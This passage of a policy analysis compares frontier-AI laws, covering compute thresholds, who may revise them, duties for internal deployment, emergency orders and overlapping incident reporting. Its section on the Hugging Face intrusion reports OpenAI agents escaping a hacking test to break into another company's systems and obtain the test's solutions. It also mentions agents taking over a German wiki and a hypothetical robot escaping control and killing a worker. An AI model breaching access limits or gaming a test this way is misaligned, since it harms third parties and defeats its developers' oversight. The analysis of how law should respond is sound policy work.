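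Researchers would also need accurate compute figures, split between pre-training and later stages. Of the companies that had released reasoning models by mid-2025, only DeepSeek had shared detailed information about its training methods or compute allocation. Erben and colleagues suggest that public authorities pay for experiments that remove one technique at a time and measure the difference. These experiments would be expensive, but without them, estimates of efficiency will depend on what developers choose to publish.

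## Who updates the threshold, and how quickly?

Training runs keep growing, so a fixed compute threshold covers more models every year. If the compute of the largest runs grows fivefold a year, the time it takes to grow tenfold is:

12 months × log 10 ÷ log 5 ≈ 17 months

A legislature that sets its threshold ten times above the largest existing model can expect someone to reach it in less than 18 months.

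Published estimates suggest that fivefold a year is about right. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, released in March 2023, and that xAI used 4.6 × 10^26 to train Grok-3, released in February 2025. That is a 22-fold increase in 23 months, or fivefold a year. Grok-3 was the first model in Epoch's data to pass 10^26 operations, 16 months after President Biden's executive order introduced that threshold. In the EU, negotiators settled the two tiers in December 2023, and the rules began to apply 20 months later. At fivefold a year, the largest training runs would have grown almost fifteenfold in those 20 months.

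### Counting the models

Epoch's data contained four models above 10^25 operations at the end of 2023 and 24 a year later. Its list now has 33, and since the newest date from mid-2025, the true number must be higher. Only Grok-3 and, more speculatively, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (1.5 × 10^26) have estimates above 10^26. Several others have no numerical estimate.

These figures are rough because most developers no longer publish their training compute, so Epoch often infers it from a model's test scores. When it tried this on models whose compute was known, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch lists another 22 models that are probably below 10^25 but might not be.

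*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models will pass each threshold by the end of 2028. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecasts how many will pass 10^26 up to 2030. Kumar and Manning give 90% intervals, while Epoch gives a conservative and an aggressive scenario.

| Forecast | Threshold | Date | Low | Median | High |
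|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Manning | 10^25 | End of 2026 | 51 | 77 | 119 |
| Kumar and Manning | 10^25 | End of 2028 | 103 | 165 | 306 |
| Kumar and Manning | 10^26 | End of 2026 | 12 | 24 | 38 |
| Kumar and Manning | 10^26 | End of 2028 | 45 | 81 | 148 |
| Epoch AI | 10^26 | Start of 2027 | 10 | 30 | 80 |
| Epoch AI | 10^26 | 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

Kumar and Manning first project the total compute that companies will devote to AI. They combine two estimates of annual growth, 3.4-fold from an analysis of chips and data centres and 6.3-fold from past training runs. They give the lower estimate three times the weight, a choice they admit is subjective, and arrive at 4.1-fold. They then assume that training released models will take 40% of the total in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They divide this training compute between large and small models in the same proportions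 as in 2017 to 2023.

When they applied the method to the years 2020–2023, the actual counts fell within its ranges. This is a weak test of the forecast because they had fitted the method to data that included those years, although they call the result considerable evidence.

In Epoch's median scenario, the compute used for the largest training run keeps growing 4.6-fold a year, which would require a $200 billion computing cluster by 2030. In the conservative scenario, companies finish the clusters they are already building and investment then levels off. Both forecasts predate GPT-5, which probably took less training compute than its predecessor. If other developers also use less training compute, fewer models will pass 10^26 FLOP than forecast.

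The counts also differ from the number of models that a law will cover. Some models are available only in China, and a company that heavily modifies an existing model may create a new one that the forecasts miss. A regulator's workload also depends on the type of duty. The EU attaches its safety duties to each model in the upper tier, whereas a large developer in California writes one framework for all its frontier models. If the same few companies trained all 81 models, California would have much less extra work than the AI Office.

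### Who may change the number

Article 51(3) of the AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary "for these thresholds to reflect the state of the art" (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 51*). The Commission can raise or lower the number. It could also add further thresholds, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*. The Code of Practice, which companies helped to draft, cannot change these rules.

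The Commission updates the threshold by delegated act, after consulting experts from each member state. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, then have three months to object, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XI*. Under *Article 97*, either institution can extend that period by another three months. At fivefold annual growth, the compute used in the largest training runs increases by about 50% in three months and more than doubles in six.

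The Commission holds the power to update the threshold for five years from 1 August 2024, and this power renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes it (activeMind.legal, *Article 97*). Either institution can revoke it at any time (Hannes Snellman, *Chapter XI*).

In California, only the legislature can change the threshold. The Department of Technology must send legislators recommendations by 1 January 2027 and every year after, according to the *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (2025). If they act on the first report on the same schedule as SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September and which took effect in January, the new threshold would apply from January 2028. The largest training runs could grow fivefold in the year between the report and the change.

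New York's statute also fixes the threshold, and the office that will oversee the law cannot ordinarily change it by issuing rules. If California changed its threshold and New York had not yet followed, the two states would lack the "unified benchmark" that Governor Hochul praised.

The FRONTIER Act, still a bill, would let the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them. South Korea's AI Basic Act leaves the compute threshold to a presidential decree, which the government can amend without passing a new law.

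| Law | Who can change the number | Direction | Timetable |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | Up or down | No deadline to act; three to six months for objections |
| California SB 53 | Legislature, with advice from the Department of Technology | Up or down | Advice every year, starting by 1 January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | Up only | Review at least every two years; at least 180 days before a change takes effect |

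### The dispute over the EU threshold

The EU is the first test of a power to update the threshold. Erben and colleagues preferred a threshold of 10^26 in the Joint Research Centre study of October 2025. Early in 2026, the Commission drew up an internal list of priorities for the AI Act's secondary legislation. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), the list included a review of the compute threshold, but an act on enforcement procedures came first. The Commission gave lower priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk.

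By April, experts and EU governments had urged the European Commission to update the threshold, but it had not committed to doing so. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that tens of models could pass 10^25 within months. The Commission accepts in its *General FAQ* that it "must adjust this threshold when necessary", but the Commission itself judges when that is.

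The threshold was still 10^25 in September 2026, and the Commission does not appear to have proposed or adopted an act to change it since. Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk (European Commission, *Article 52*), but it does not appear to have done so. Without that list, outsiders have to rely on estimates like Epoch's to judge how many models the threshold covers.

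#### The case for and against 10^26

The case for raising the threshold is that legislators meant the upper tier for the most advanced models, yet Epoch's list includes Aramco's Metabrain, which took 1.1 × 10^25 operations to train, while Grok-3 took about 42 times as many. Rebutting the presumption for a model like Metabrain takes time for both the provider and the AI Office. Under Kumar and Manning's median forecast, moving the threshold to 10^26 would remove roughly 50 of the 77 models expected by the end of 2026.

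However, some of those 50 might be among the best. Epoch puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 operations, and GPT-5 probably took less. If those estimates are right, a threshold of 10^26 would have excluded GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship of August 2025, from the presumption. The Commission would have had to designate it to hold OpenAI to the upper-tier duties. A smaller increase, say to 3 × 10^25, would exclude models like Metabrain with less risk of excluding a leading one.

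So the Commission has good reason to be cautious, but it should still say what it expects to do. A company planning a model at 2 × 10^25 operations would benefit from knowing whether the threshold is likely to change before it finishes training.

#### The scientific panel

The Commission appointed a scientific panel of 60 independent experts in June 2026. They serve two-year terms, and their remit includes classifying models, according to The Brussels Times. The panel's alerts can lead the Commission to designate a model that is below the threshold, but the panel cannot change the threshold or exempt a model above it.

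So far the panel has concentrated on risks. After a special meeting on 9 October, it contributed questions for OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had escaped containment. At its second regular meeting, on 23 November, members discussed how to approach model evaluations, hacking, manipulation, weapons and loss of control. The European Commission's account, *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, does not mention the compute threshold. Members may propose topics for future work, so the panel could still consider it.

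### Certainty and control against speed

A company plans a large training run months in advance and needs to know which rules will apply when it finishes. If an official can lower the threshold at any time, the law may cover a model at release that it didn't cover when training began. An expected increase that never comes also causes trouble, because companies may have planned for lighter duties. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this problem by delaying any change for at least 180 days and applying it only to later obligations.

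There is also a democratic objection to letting officials change the threshold. A tenfold change can decide whether dozens of models carry legal duties, and legislators may not want to leave that choice to officials whom companies can lobby. California's legislators took the power to change the threshold away from the Attorney General in response to opponents of SB 53.

But the law's reach changes even if the number stays the same. The EU threshold covered four models in 2023 and at least 33 by mid-2025, on Epoch's estimates. If legislators wanted to regulate only a handful of the most advanced models, the law moves further from their intent each year unless someone adjusts the number. Democratic control is therefore a reason to revise the threshold regularly, as well as not to leave revision to officials.

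The elected politicians in the EU's Parliament and Council can block a delegated act that changes the threshold, but they cannot quickly change it themselves. If the Commission does nothing, they would have to amend the Act, and normally only the Commission can propose an amendment. Governments that wanted a new threshold in 2026 could therefore do little more than ask the Commission for one.

A fixed timetable for reviewing the thresholds would help more than a broader power to change them. The federal bill requires the Under Secretary to review the thresholds at least every two years and publish the reasons, even if nothing changes. A similar duty in the EU would have forced the Commission to explain why it kept 10^25. But two years is a long interval, because the compute used in the largest training runs would grow 25-fold in that time at the rate assumed here. California's annual review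 fits this growth better, but the legislature can ignore it.

### A threshold relative to the leading model

Legislators could avoid repeated decisions about the threshold by putting a formula in the law. Kumar and Manning examine "frontier-connected" thresholds, which depend on the largest training run so far. A regulator might identify the model trained with the most compute at the start of each quarter and cover every model trained that quarter with at least a tenth as much.

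If Grok-3 were the reference, the threshold would be 4.6 × 10^25 operations. GPT-4.5 would be above it, while Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o, both at 3.8 × 10^25, would be below.

The number of new models covered would stay fairly steady. Kumar and Manning's median estimate is 14 to 16 a year from 2025 to 2028, with a range of 6 to 35 across those years. A narrower rule that covered only models within about a factor of three of the largest would include 6 to 8 a year. A regulator could plan its staffing without knowing how fast training runs will grow. The approach also fits the AI Act's relative definition of high-impact capabilities.

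Its main weakness is that one company's decision changes the legal position of all the others. Before Grok-3, the largest estimate on Epoch's list was 5 × 10^25 operations, for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, so the threshold would have been 5 × 10^24. Grok-3 would have raised it ninefold at the next quarterly update. A new model of Llama's size would then have fallen outside the law, even though the update would not have made such a model any safer.

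A relative threshold stops covering a model once enough stronger ones appear, and whether that matters depends on the risk. European Commission guidance allows for "potential societal adaptation to increasingly advanced models", and hacking is a plausible example. Once companies have patched the flaws that one generation of models can find, a model of the same strength does less damage. But a model that can help someone make a biological weapon stays dangerous however many stronger models follow, so for that risk a relative threshold would stop covering models too early.

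A relative threshold also depends on the leading model's training compute, which companies keep secret. A developer can work out its own training compute but not a rival's, and if the estimate for the leading model were off by a factor of 2.2, everyone's threshold would be off by the same factor. A regulator would have to get the largest figure from the company that trained the model and regularly publish an official threshold. Other developers could then work out roughly how much compute the leader had used.

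### Falling costs and a power only to raise

The U.S. House of Representatives bill requires the Under Secretary to set each threshold so that it covers the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and leaves out the others. The Under Secretary must consider inflation, the cost of training, and advances in hardware and algorithms, but can only raise the thresholds, not lower them.

Raising the threshold would keep smaller companies outside the law's scope as computing gets cheaper and more companies, including some well behind the leaders, can afford 10^26 operations. If the price per operation halved, a training run that costs about $100 million at SB 1047's prices would cost $50 million. By Kumar and Manning's median estimates, raising the threshold from 10^26 to 10^27 would reduce the number of models covered at the end of 2028 from 81 to 27.

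Better algorithms have the opposite effect, because developers can reach the same ability with fewer operations. Suppose a dangerous ability takes 1.2 × 10^26 operations today and the requirement halves every year. By the first two-year review it would take 3 × 10^25, well below the threshold. Under the bill's criteria the threshold should then be lowered, but the Under Secretary could not lower it. The spending test has the same problem. A laboratory that once needed $1.2 billion to build such a model might need only $600 million, which would keep it out of the tier that has to write a safety framework.

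Supporters of a one-way power to raise the threshold can reply that it protects start-ups and researchers from an official who wants to regulate more of the industry. Congress could still lower the threshold itself. They could add that a lower threshold is a clumsy response to better algorithms, since it would cover many harmless models along with the dangerous one.

That last point is right, but it is a reason to let regulators designate individual models, as the Commission can, and the bill does not give them that power. Even the bill's emergency power to suspend a model applies only to frontier models, so it could not be used against a dangerous model below the threshold.

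An increase could also be hard to undo. If the Under Secretary raised the threshold to 10^27 and a model at 5 × 10^26 then proved dangerous, the official would want to restore the old threshold. Agencies can usually repeal their own regulations, but a company could argue that the bill permits only increases. Meanwhile, section 9(b) might stop states from requiring incident reports about the models that the increase had exempted. A cautious official might therefore never raise the threshold. Congress could solve this by letting the Under Secretary reverse an earlier increase, with 10^26 as the minimum.

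## Should duties begin at training, internal use or release?

A developer usually has a working model well before its customers do. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. He also cites a METR estimate from early 2026 that the best internal models were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones. Staff may use an unreleased model to write code, review security or help build its successor, and for some of this work the model needs access to the company's own code and computing resources.

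If a model attacks another company or sabotages the research it is helping with while its developer is still using it internally, a law whose duties begin at release applies too late. If the developer never releases the model, the law never applies. The drawback of starting duties at training is that the law also covers experiments that may fail or pose no danger.

### The European Union: placing on the market

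Article 2 of the AI Act covers companies that place AI systems on the EU market or put them into service. Putting a system into service expressly includes supplying it for a company's "own use in the Union". For general-purpose models, Article 2 mentions only placing on the market, which happens when a provider first supplies the model in the EU as part of its business, for distribution or use, even if it charges nothing.

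On a narrow reading, a developer that keeps a model to itself has not supplied it to anyone, so it has no duties as the model's provider. Several other passages support this reading. The definition of a general-purpose model excludes research models and prototypes that are not yet on the market. Under Recital 97, the provider's obligations begin when the model is placed on the market. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market or a system goes into service.

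Pistillo sets out two routes to the opposite result. The first is to interpret "placing on the market" broadly enough to include supplying a model to the company's own staff for business purposes. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines offer some support for this reading, because their examples of placing on the market include a model "used for internal processes". But Pistillo has doubts about it because it would remove most of the difference between placing on the market and putting into service.

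He finds the second route more persuasive. Under Recital 97, if a provider builds its own model into its own AI system and puts that system into service, the model counts as placed on the market. Most internal use involves a system, because a model needs an interface and tools to do much useful work. Suppose a US developer gives its engineers in Dublin a coding agent based on an unreleased model. The agent is a system, and the developer has put it into service for its own use in the EU. On this reading, the model is on the market even though no customer can buy it.

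The same recital limits the argument by exempting a provider's own model if the company uses it for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect anyone's rights. An agent that summarises staff meetings would qualify, but one that writes most of the code for the company's next commercial model is a harder case. The developer would say that customers buy the finished model, not the agent, while the Commission could reply that the product would not exist without the agent.

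A recital can help a court interpret an article but cannot override it. The second route therefore works only if "placing on the market" can be read the way Recital 97 reads it. The narrow reading fits the wording of Article 2 better, but its result is odd. If a company used two systems internally, the Act could apply to the one built on a specialised model but not to the one built on a more capable general-purpose model.

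#### Research and the whole life cycle

Even if the Act generally covers internal use, Article 2(6) exempts models and systems that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. Recital 25 treats "product-oriented research" separately, which would weaken a developer's claim that all its AI research is science. To find the boundary, Pistillo looks to the EU's chemicals regulation, REACH, which has lighter rules for small-scale experiments under controlled conditions than for research aimed at developing a product. By analogy, a small model that researchers train to study deception would be exempt, but a model that helps the company use its chips more efficiently would not. The boundary is still blurred because a discovery made with the first model may end up in the company's next product.

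Companies that sign the safety chapter of the Code of Practice must also assess risks before release, and the Code lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk. But these commitments apply to models that the Act covers, so they do not settle whether the Act covers a model that never reaches customers.

Suppose two developers each use an equally capable model internally for six months. One then releases its model in the EU, and the other deletes its model. The first developer should have been managing systemic risk the whole time. On the narrow reading, the second never had to, although its model was just as dangerous during those months. Halfway through, the developers might not have known whether they would release their models, and therefore whether this duty applied to them.

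The Commission's guidelines reduce this problem in the common case where a provider already has an earlier version of a model on the EU market. They treat all versions from the same main pre-training run as one model, so the provider can hardly argue that a later, unreleased version falls outside the Act.

### The United States: a different event for each duty

California's SB 53 avoids much of this difficulty by attaching different duties to different events. The table compares it with the AI Act and the federal bill.

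| Law | From the start of training | During internal use | At release |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, upper tier | Notification; risk management for a model the provider goes on to release | Disputed for a model that the provider never releases | Full duties |
| California SB 53 | Incident reports | Large developers: framework covers internal use, with summaries to the state every three months | Transparency report |
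| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Incident reports; emergency orders | Large developers: framework and regular summaries; emergency orders against any frontier developer | Transparency report |

Under California law, a company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training a frontier model. It "deploys" the model only by making it available to a third party for purposes such as use or copying. Giving the model to an outside laboratory for evaluation does not count as deployment. A company can therefore have incident-reporting duties for months before it deploys the model and has to publish a transparency report.

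Under SB 53, large developers must cover internal use in their safety frameworks and, every three months, send the California Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from that use. As Gluck points out, the law does not explicitly require particular tests. The summaries will therefore be only as informative as the assessments developers choose to make.

New York's RAISE Act copies these provisions, except that the reports go to the Department of Financial Services. Illinois's SB 315 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents, according to the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation.

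The FRONTIER Act would require a large developer's framework to explain how the company decides whether to use a model internally and whether to release it. The company would send summaries of the risks from internal use every three months, or on another schedule agreed with the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Verification organisations would also have to assess internal use by the largest developers.

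The U.S. House of Representatives bill may have a gap at the start of training. It defines a foundation model as one "made available or used in interstate or foreign commerce". A model that writes code for a commercial product plainly meets this definition. A half-trained model that nobody has used may not, in which case it could not be a frontier model either. Yet other parts of the bill cover developers that have only begun training and let the government suspend the "development" of a frontier model. Congress could remove the doubt by adding "developed" to the definition.

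### Emergency orders

Under section 8 of the U.S. House bill, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, internal use or release of a frontier model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", so evidence of smaller harms would not be enough.

The process starts with a provisional order, which the Secretary can issue on a preliminary determination without a technical assessment. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip both if the danger is too imminent. The developer has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days from the request to decide. Except on constitutional claims, no court can review a provisional order before the Secretary issues a final one. A provisional order can last 45 days, so a developer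 might lose the use of its best model for that long before a court considers whether the Secretary was right.

The Secretary could limit an order to forbidding tests that lack a particular safeguard, or use by certain people. Every order must state the criteria for lifting it and describe any corrective action that would remove the danger. Unless it provides otherwise, the order also covers modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on the model's outputs, whatever their size, which would prevent a developer from escaping an order by distilling the model into a smaller one. A violation could cost $10 million a day, and people who wilfully violated an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

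The Secretary can only use this power against a danger that someone has discovered. Researchers or customers may notice a problem in a public model. For an internal model, the government would depend on the developer's reports or a whistleblower. The largest companies would also have a verification organisation, which would have to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary. A company below the large tier would send no regular summaries, so the government might hear nothing until an incident occurred.

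### The Hugging Face intrusion

During OpenAI's July 2026 test of hacking abilities, its agents left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's production systems. Küsters writes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that they did this to obtain solutions to the test. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that two OpenAI models took part, including its flagship, Sol. OpenAI said the model mainly responsible was an internal research model it had never released.

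The intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out, as it reported in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). OpenAI disclosed this publicly the next day. OpenAI and Hugging Face jointly described it as an "unprecedented cyber incident", according to IAPP's *Notes from the AI Governance Center*.

The incident is a good test of the laws because the harm occurred outside the developer while the main model was still internal. The table gives the most likely answers under each law.

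| Law | Was the model covered? | Was the event reportable? | Who receives the report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Doubtful for the research model; likely for Sol if it was already on the EU market | Probably, if the model was covered | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| California SB 53 | Only if its training passed 10^26 operations | Unclear | Office of Emergency Services |
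| New York RAISE Act | No, because the law was not yet in force | Unclear, even if it had been | Department of Financial Services |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Would depend on the same compute threshold | Probably, as a loss of control | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |

#### Under the AI Act

Küsters argues that Article 2(8) exempts testing done before a model reaches the market and that the duty to report serious incidents depends on market access. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* also describes the Article 55 duties as beginning when a model is placed on the market. On this view, OpenAI had no duty to report the research model's actions.

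Pistillo's broader reading might not change that result. He argues that the Act covers models in internal use, but accepts that research and testing before any deployment probably fall outside it. The result could therefore depend on whether OpenAI's staff already used the research model for ordinary work. The testing exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions", but that phrase describes tests that a company plans to run outside the laboratory, and OpenAI had intended to keep this test contained.

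The case for a duty to report is stronger for Sol. If OpenAI had already placed Sol on the EU market, Article 55 required the company to track and report serious incidents involving the model. Testing a new use of a marketed model is not testing before release. The same would be true of the research model if OpenAI had developed it from the same pre-training run as a marketed model, but outsiders do not know whether it did.

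The event probably met the definition of a serious incident. The European Commission counts major security breaches as serious incidents, although its examples mostly concern the theft or escape of a model's weights. Unlike a company blog post, a report to the AI Office would have had to describe the chain of events and OpenAI's response. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists further contents, including a root cause analysis, the inputs to the model and any safeguards that failed.

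OpenAI does not appear to have said publicly what, if anything, it told the AI Office about Hugging Face. It did file an EU incident report in a separate case, in which its agents took over a German wiki. OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* says the company's governance framework explains how its safety and security practices align with the EU Code.

*欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face intrusion from a company blog post. He urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively. OpenAI may not have broken the law, because the duty to report may not have applied, or the AI Office could have received a confidential report that Benifei had not seen. But if OpenAI had no duty to tell the Office,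 that gap in the law is more serious than one company's failure to comply.

#### Under the American laws

OpenAI's revenue is far above SB 53's $500 million threshold, and SB 53 does not exempt unreleased models. But California requires reports only about frontier models, which are those trained with more than 10^26 operations. If neither model passed that limit, the state only encouraged OpenAI to report. Outsiders do not know whether either model did.

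The definition of a critical safety incident presents a further difficulty. Gluck lists four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception to evade its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased risk

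Nobody appears to have been hurt, and there is no sign of $1 billion in damage. Gluck's summary adds loss of property to the third kind, which might have included Hugging Face's losses, but the enacted wording appears to require death or injury. The remaining possibility is deception. The agents evaded OpenAI's controls, but a model can break through a technical barrier without deceiving anyone. The Institute for Law & AI found it "far from clear" whether SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 required disclosure of the breach.

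OpenAI might also have had to mention the danger in its next quarterly summary to California, but only if a test counts as "internal use" rather than as part of development, which the company could dispute.

The FRONTIER Act would probably have given a clearer answer. Its definition of a critical safety incident includes "loss of control" of a frontier model, even if no one is hurt. OpenAI could still argue that it never lost control because it could have stopped its agents at any time. But the ordinary meaning of "loss of control" covers agents attacking a company that their developer never meant them to attack. The incident report would have to state whether the incident involved internal use of the model.

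An emergency order would have been less certain. A model that breaks into another company without human direction might plausibly cause far more damage next time, but the Secretary would have had to show that the risk was imminent. OpenAI identified its agents' role a week after the intrusion ended, so an order could at most have prevented a repeat.

An order to stop a model also works only if its developer can carry it out. Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, according to UVA Darden's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026). The bill would require developers of certain powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. They cited the intrusion as a reason for the bill.

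None of these frontier rules specifically requires a developer to warn a company if the developer's model has attacked it. The AI Act and the state laws require reports to public authorities, as the FRONTIER Act would. A direct warning may be more useful than a report to a regulator for a victim trying to find out who is in its systems. Legislators could require such a warning without deciding when the other duties should begin.

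### The case for waiting until release

Supporters of starting duties at release worry first that earlier duties could hamper research. Developers have to test for dangerous abilities to find them, and a model in training may fail in new ways every week. If a company had to report each failure, it might run fewer tests or write vaguer records. UVA Darden quotes a commentator, Laseter, who similarly warns that rules could unintentionally discourage voluntary reporting and leave governments knowing less.

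This is a good argument against requiring a licence for every experiment, but a weaker one against requiring a company to report an experiment that has harmed someone outside it. The law can treat research lightly because controlled conditions limit the damage, but the Hugging Face test was no longer under control. A legislature could exempt failures that stay inside the test environment and require a report once a model gets out of it. To encourage companies to be candid, it could also bar regulators from fining a company on the basis of a report it filed promptly.

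Confidentiality is another concern, because an unreleased model may be a company's most valuable secret and even a summary of its abilities could help a rival. SB 53 sends summaries about internal use to a state office instead of publishing them, and the FRONTIER Act would restrict access to officials who need the information. These protections address the concern that rivals would read public reports, but spies or thieves could still target the government's files, so officials have reason to collect only the detail they can protect.

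In the EU, the strongest argument for starting duties later is jurisdiction. The AI Act regulates what companies supply or use in Europe, and a model used only by engineers in San Francisco may have no connection with Europe. Pistillo argues that the Act could still apply to the AI system containing that model if staff in Europe used the system's output. On that view, which is a very broad reading of a product law, sending a single research memo produced by the system to an office in Paris might bring the system under EU law. A developer could also avoid this by keeping the output from its European staff.

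California does not have this problem with developers based there, so it is better placed to supervise their internal use. The EU would still have an interest in incidents that harm companies or people in Europe, wherever the model runs.

All three arguments allow some duties to start before release. Incident reporting makes sense from the start of training, because a model can escape or attack someone at any stage. The duty to assess the risks of internal use can reasonably apply before a company gives a model to its staff. Public documents can wait until outsiders have access. The US laws follow roughly this order, but they define incidents too narrowly to make full use of it.

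### What would settle the European question

The Court of Justice of the European Union could give the most authoritative answer on whether a provider places a model on the market by using it only in its own systems. The question could reach the EU courts if the Commission fined a provider over an unreleased model and the provider challenged the fine, but a final judgment could take years.

The Commission could give a faster answer by revising its guidelines. It would need to explain whether using a model to build the next commercial model is a "purely internal process" under Recital 97, and when testing ends and putting into service begins. An example of an unreleased model harming another company during a test would be especially useful. The guidelines would not bind the courts, but companies would know how the Commission intended to enforce the Act.

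Legislators could remove more of the doubt by amending Article 2 to cover providers that put general-purpose models into service for their own use. That would bring most internal use in the EU under the Act but leave the exemption for earlier testing. To cover a case like Hugging Face reliably, legislators would also have to require incident reports when a model under test causes harm outside the developer's systems.

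## How far the laws differ and what the differences cost

From 1 January 2027, a company with a leading model will have to follow frontier rules from the EU and three US states. California's SB 53 already applies, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect that day. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Dougherty, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). Trade groups say such overlaps are expensive. The cost depends on how much each new law adds to what a company already does for the others.

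### The duties side by side

The California and Illinois columns below follow the statutory texts in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The New York column relies on Gluck's chart of the amended law, and Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms New York's 72-hour deadline. The EU deadlines and the rule on outside evaluators come from CSIS. All entries apply to the largest developers.

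| Duty | EU Code, safety chapter | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Sent to the AI Office; public summary where needed to manage risk | Published | Published | Published, from 2028 |
| Report on each new model | Sent to the AI Office, normally by release | Published by release | Published by release | Published by release, with machine-readable risk summaries |
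| Deadline for reporting incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Outside check | Outside evaluators test the model, with two exceptions | None; the company says how far it used outside evaluators | None; the company says how far it used outside evaluators | Annual audit of compliance, from 2028 |
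| Whistleblower protection | Mainly through a separate EU directive | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The EU figure is the maximum fine under Article 101 of the AI Act, which applies whether or not a company has signed the Code. The Code itself sets no fines.

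The three state laws are very similar. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes them as using "the same core regulatory template". California and Illinois require the same seven basic facts in a model report and, from large developers, the same four summaries of risk work. Both states accept this information in a system card, the technical document that developers already publish with a new model. A developer can therefore use one document for both states, provided the summaries are machine-readable, as Illinois requires.

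Illinois and New York both make large developers register and pay a share of the running costs of each state's law. Developers must renew their registration every year in Illinois and every two years in New York. Either state can charge $1,000 a day for a missing registration.

The more important differences are in outside checks and penalties. An Illinois auditor examines whether the company has followed the statute and its own framework, while an evaluator under the EU Code tests what the model can do. A company that has paid for one still needs the other. A developer with $20 billion in annual turnover could face an EU fine of up to $600 million, against $1 million for a first violation in any of the three states. That gives it good reason to design its compliance work around the EU rules first.

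### Nine frameworks compared

CSIS made the broadest comparison of frontier rules, covering nine frameworks up to June 2026. Six are US state bills: SB 53, RAISE, SB 315, the vetoed SB 1047, and the pending bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. The others are the safety chapter of the EU Code, the voluntary commitments that 20 AI companies signed in Seoul in 2024, and a transparency framework that Anthropic proposed to legislators.

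Under all nine, the developer writes a safety framework, assesses its models' risks, takes measures to reduce them, and publishes the framework, if only in redacted or summary form. Eight also require security measures, such as protecting model weights from theft. All but RAISE and the Seoul commitments include whistleblower protections.

The nine frameworks differ much more on scope. SB 1047 would have placed duties on computing providers and auditors as well as developers, whereas SB 53 and RAISE cover only developers. The EU covers more models and more dangers than any current state law.

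CSIS thinks the state and EU rules are similar because the same companies, academics and campaigners worked on all of them between 2023 and 2025, not because the states imported the EU's rules. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio campaigned for SB 1047 and then chaired a working group on the EU Code. Rishi Bommasani co-wrote the California report and was vice-chair of another working group on the Code.

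The sample favours a finding of convergence, which makes the study less useful for estimating compliance costs. Only three of the nine frameworks are state laws, and the Seoul commitments and Anthropic's proposal reflect what companies were already willing to do. The categories are also broad, so a framework that covers only weapons, hacking and loss of control counts the same as one that also covers manipulation, although the second takes more work to comply with. The study is good evidence that a developer can organise its compliance around one process, but it does not measure what that process costs.

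### One incident, several reports

A hypothetical developer has signed the Code and earns $20 billion a year. It sells a model, trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, in Europe and all three states. On the morning of Friday 4 December 2026, it learns that the model escaped its operators' control while running robots in a Rotterdam warehouse and killed a worker. The warehouse has since switched the robots off, so nobody else is in danger.

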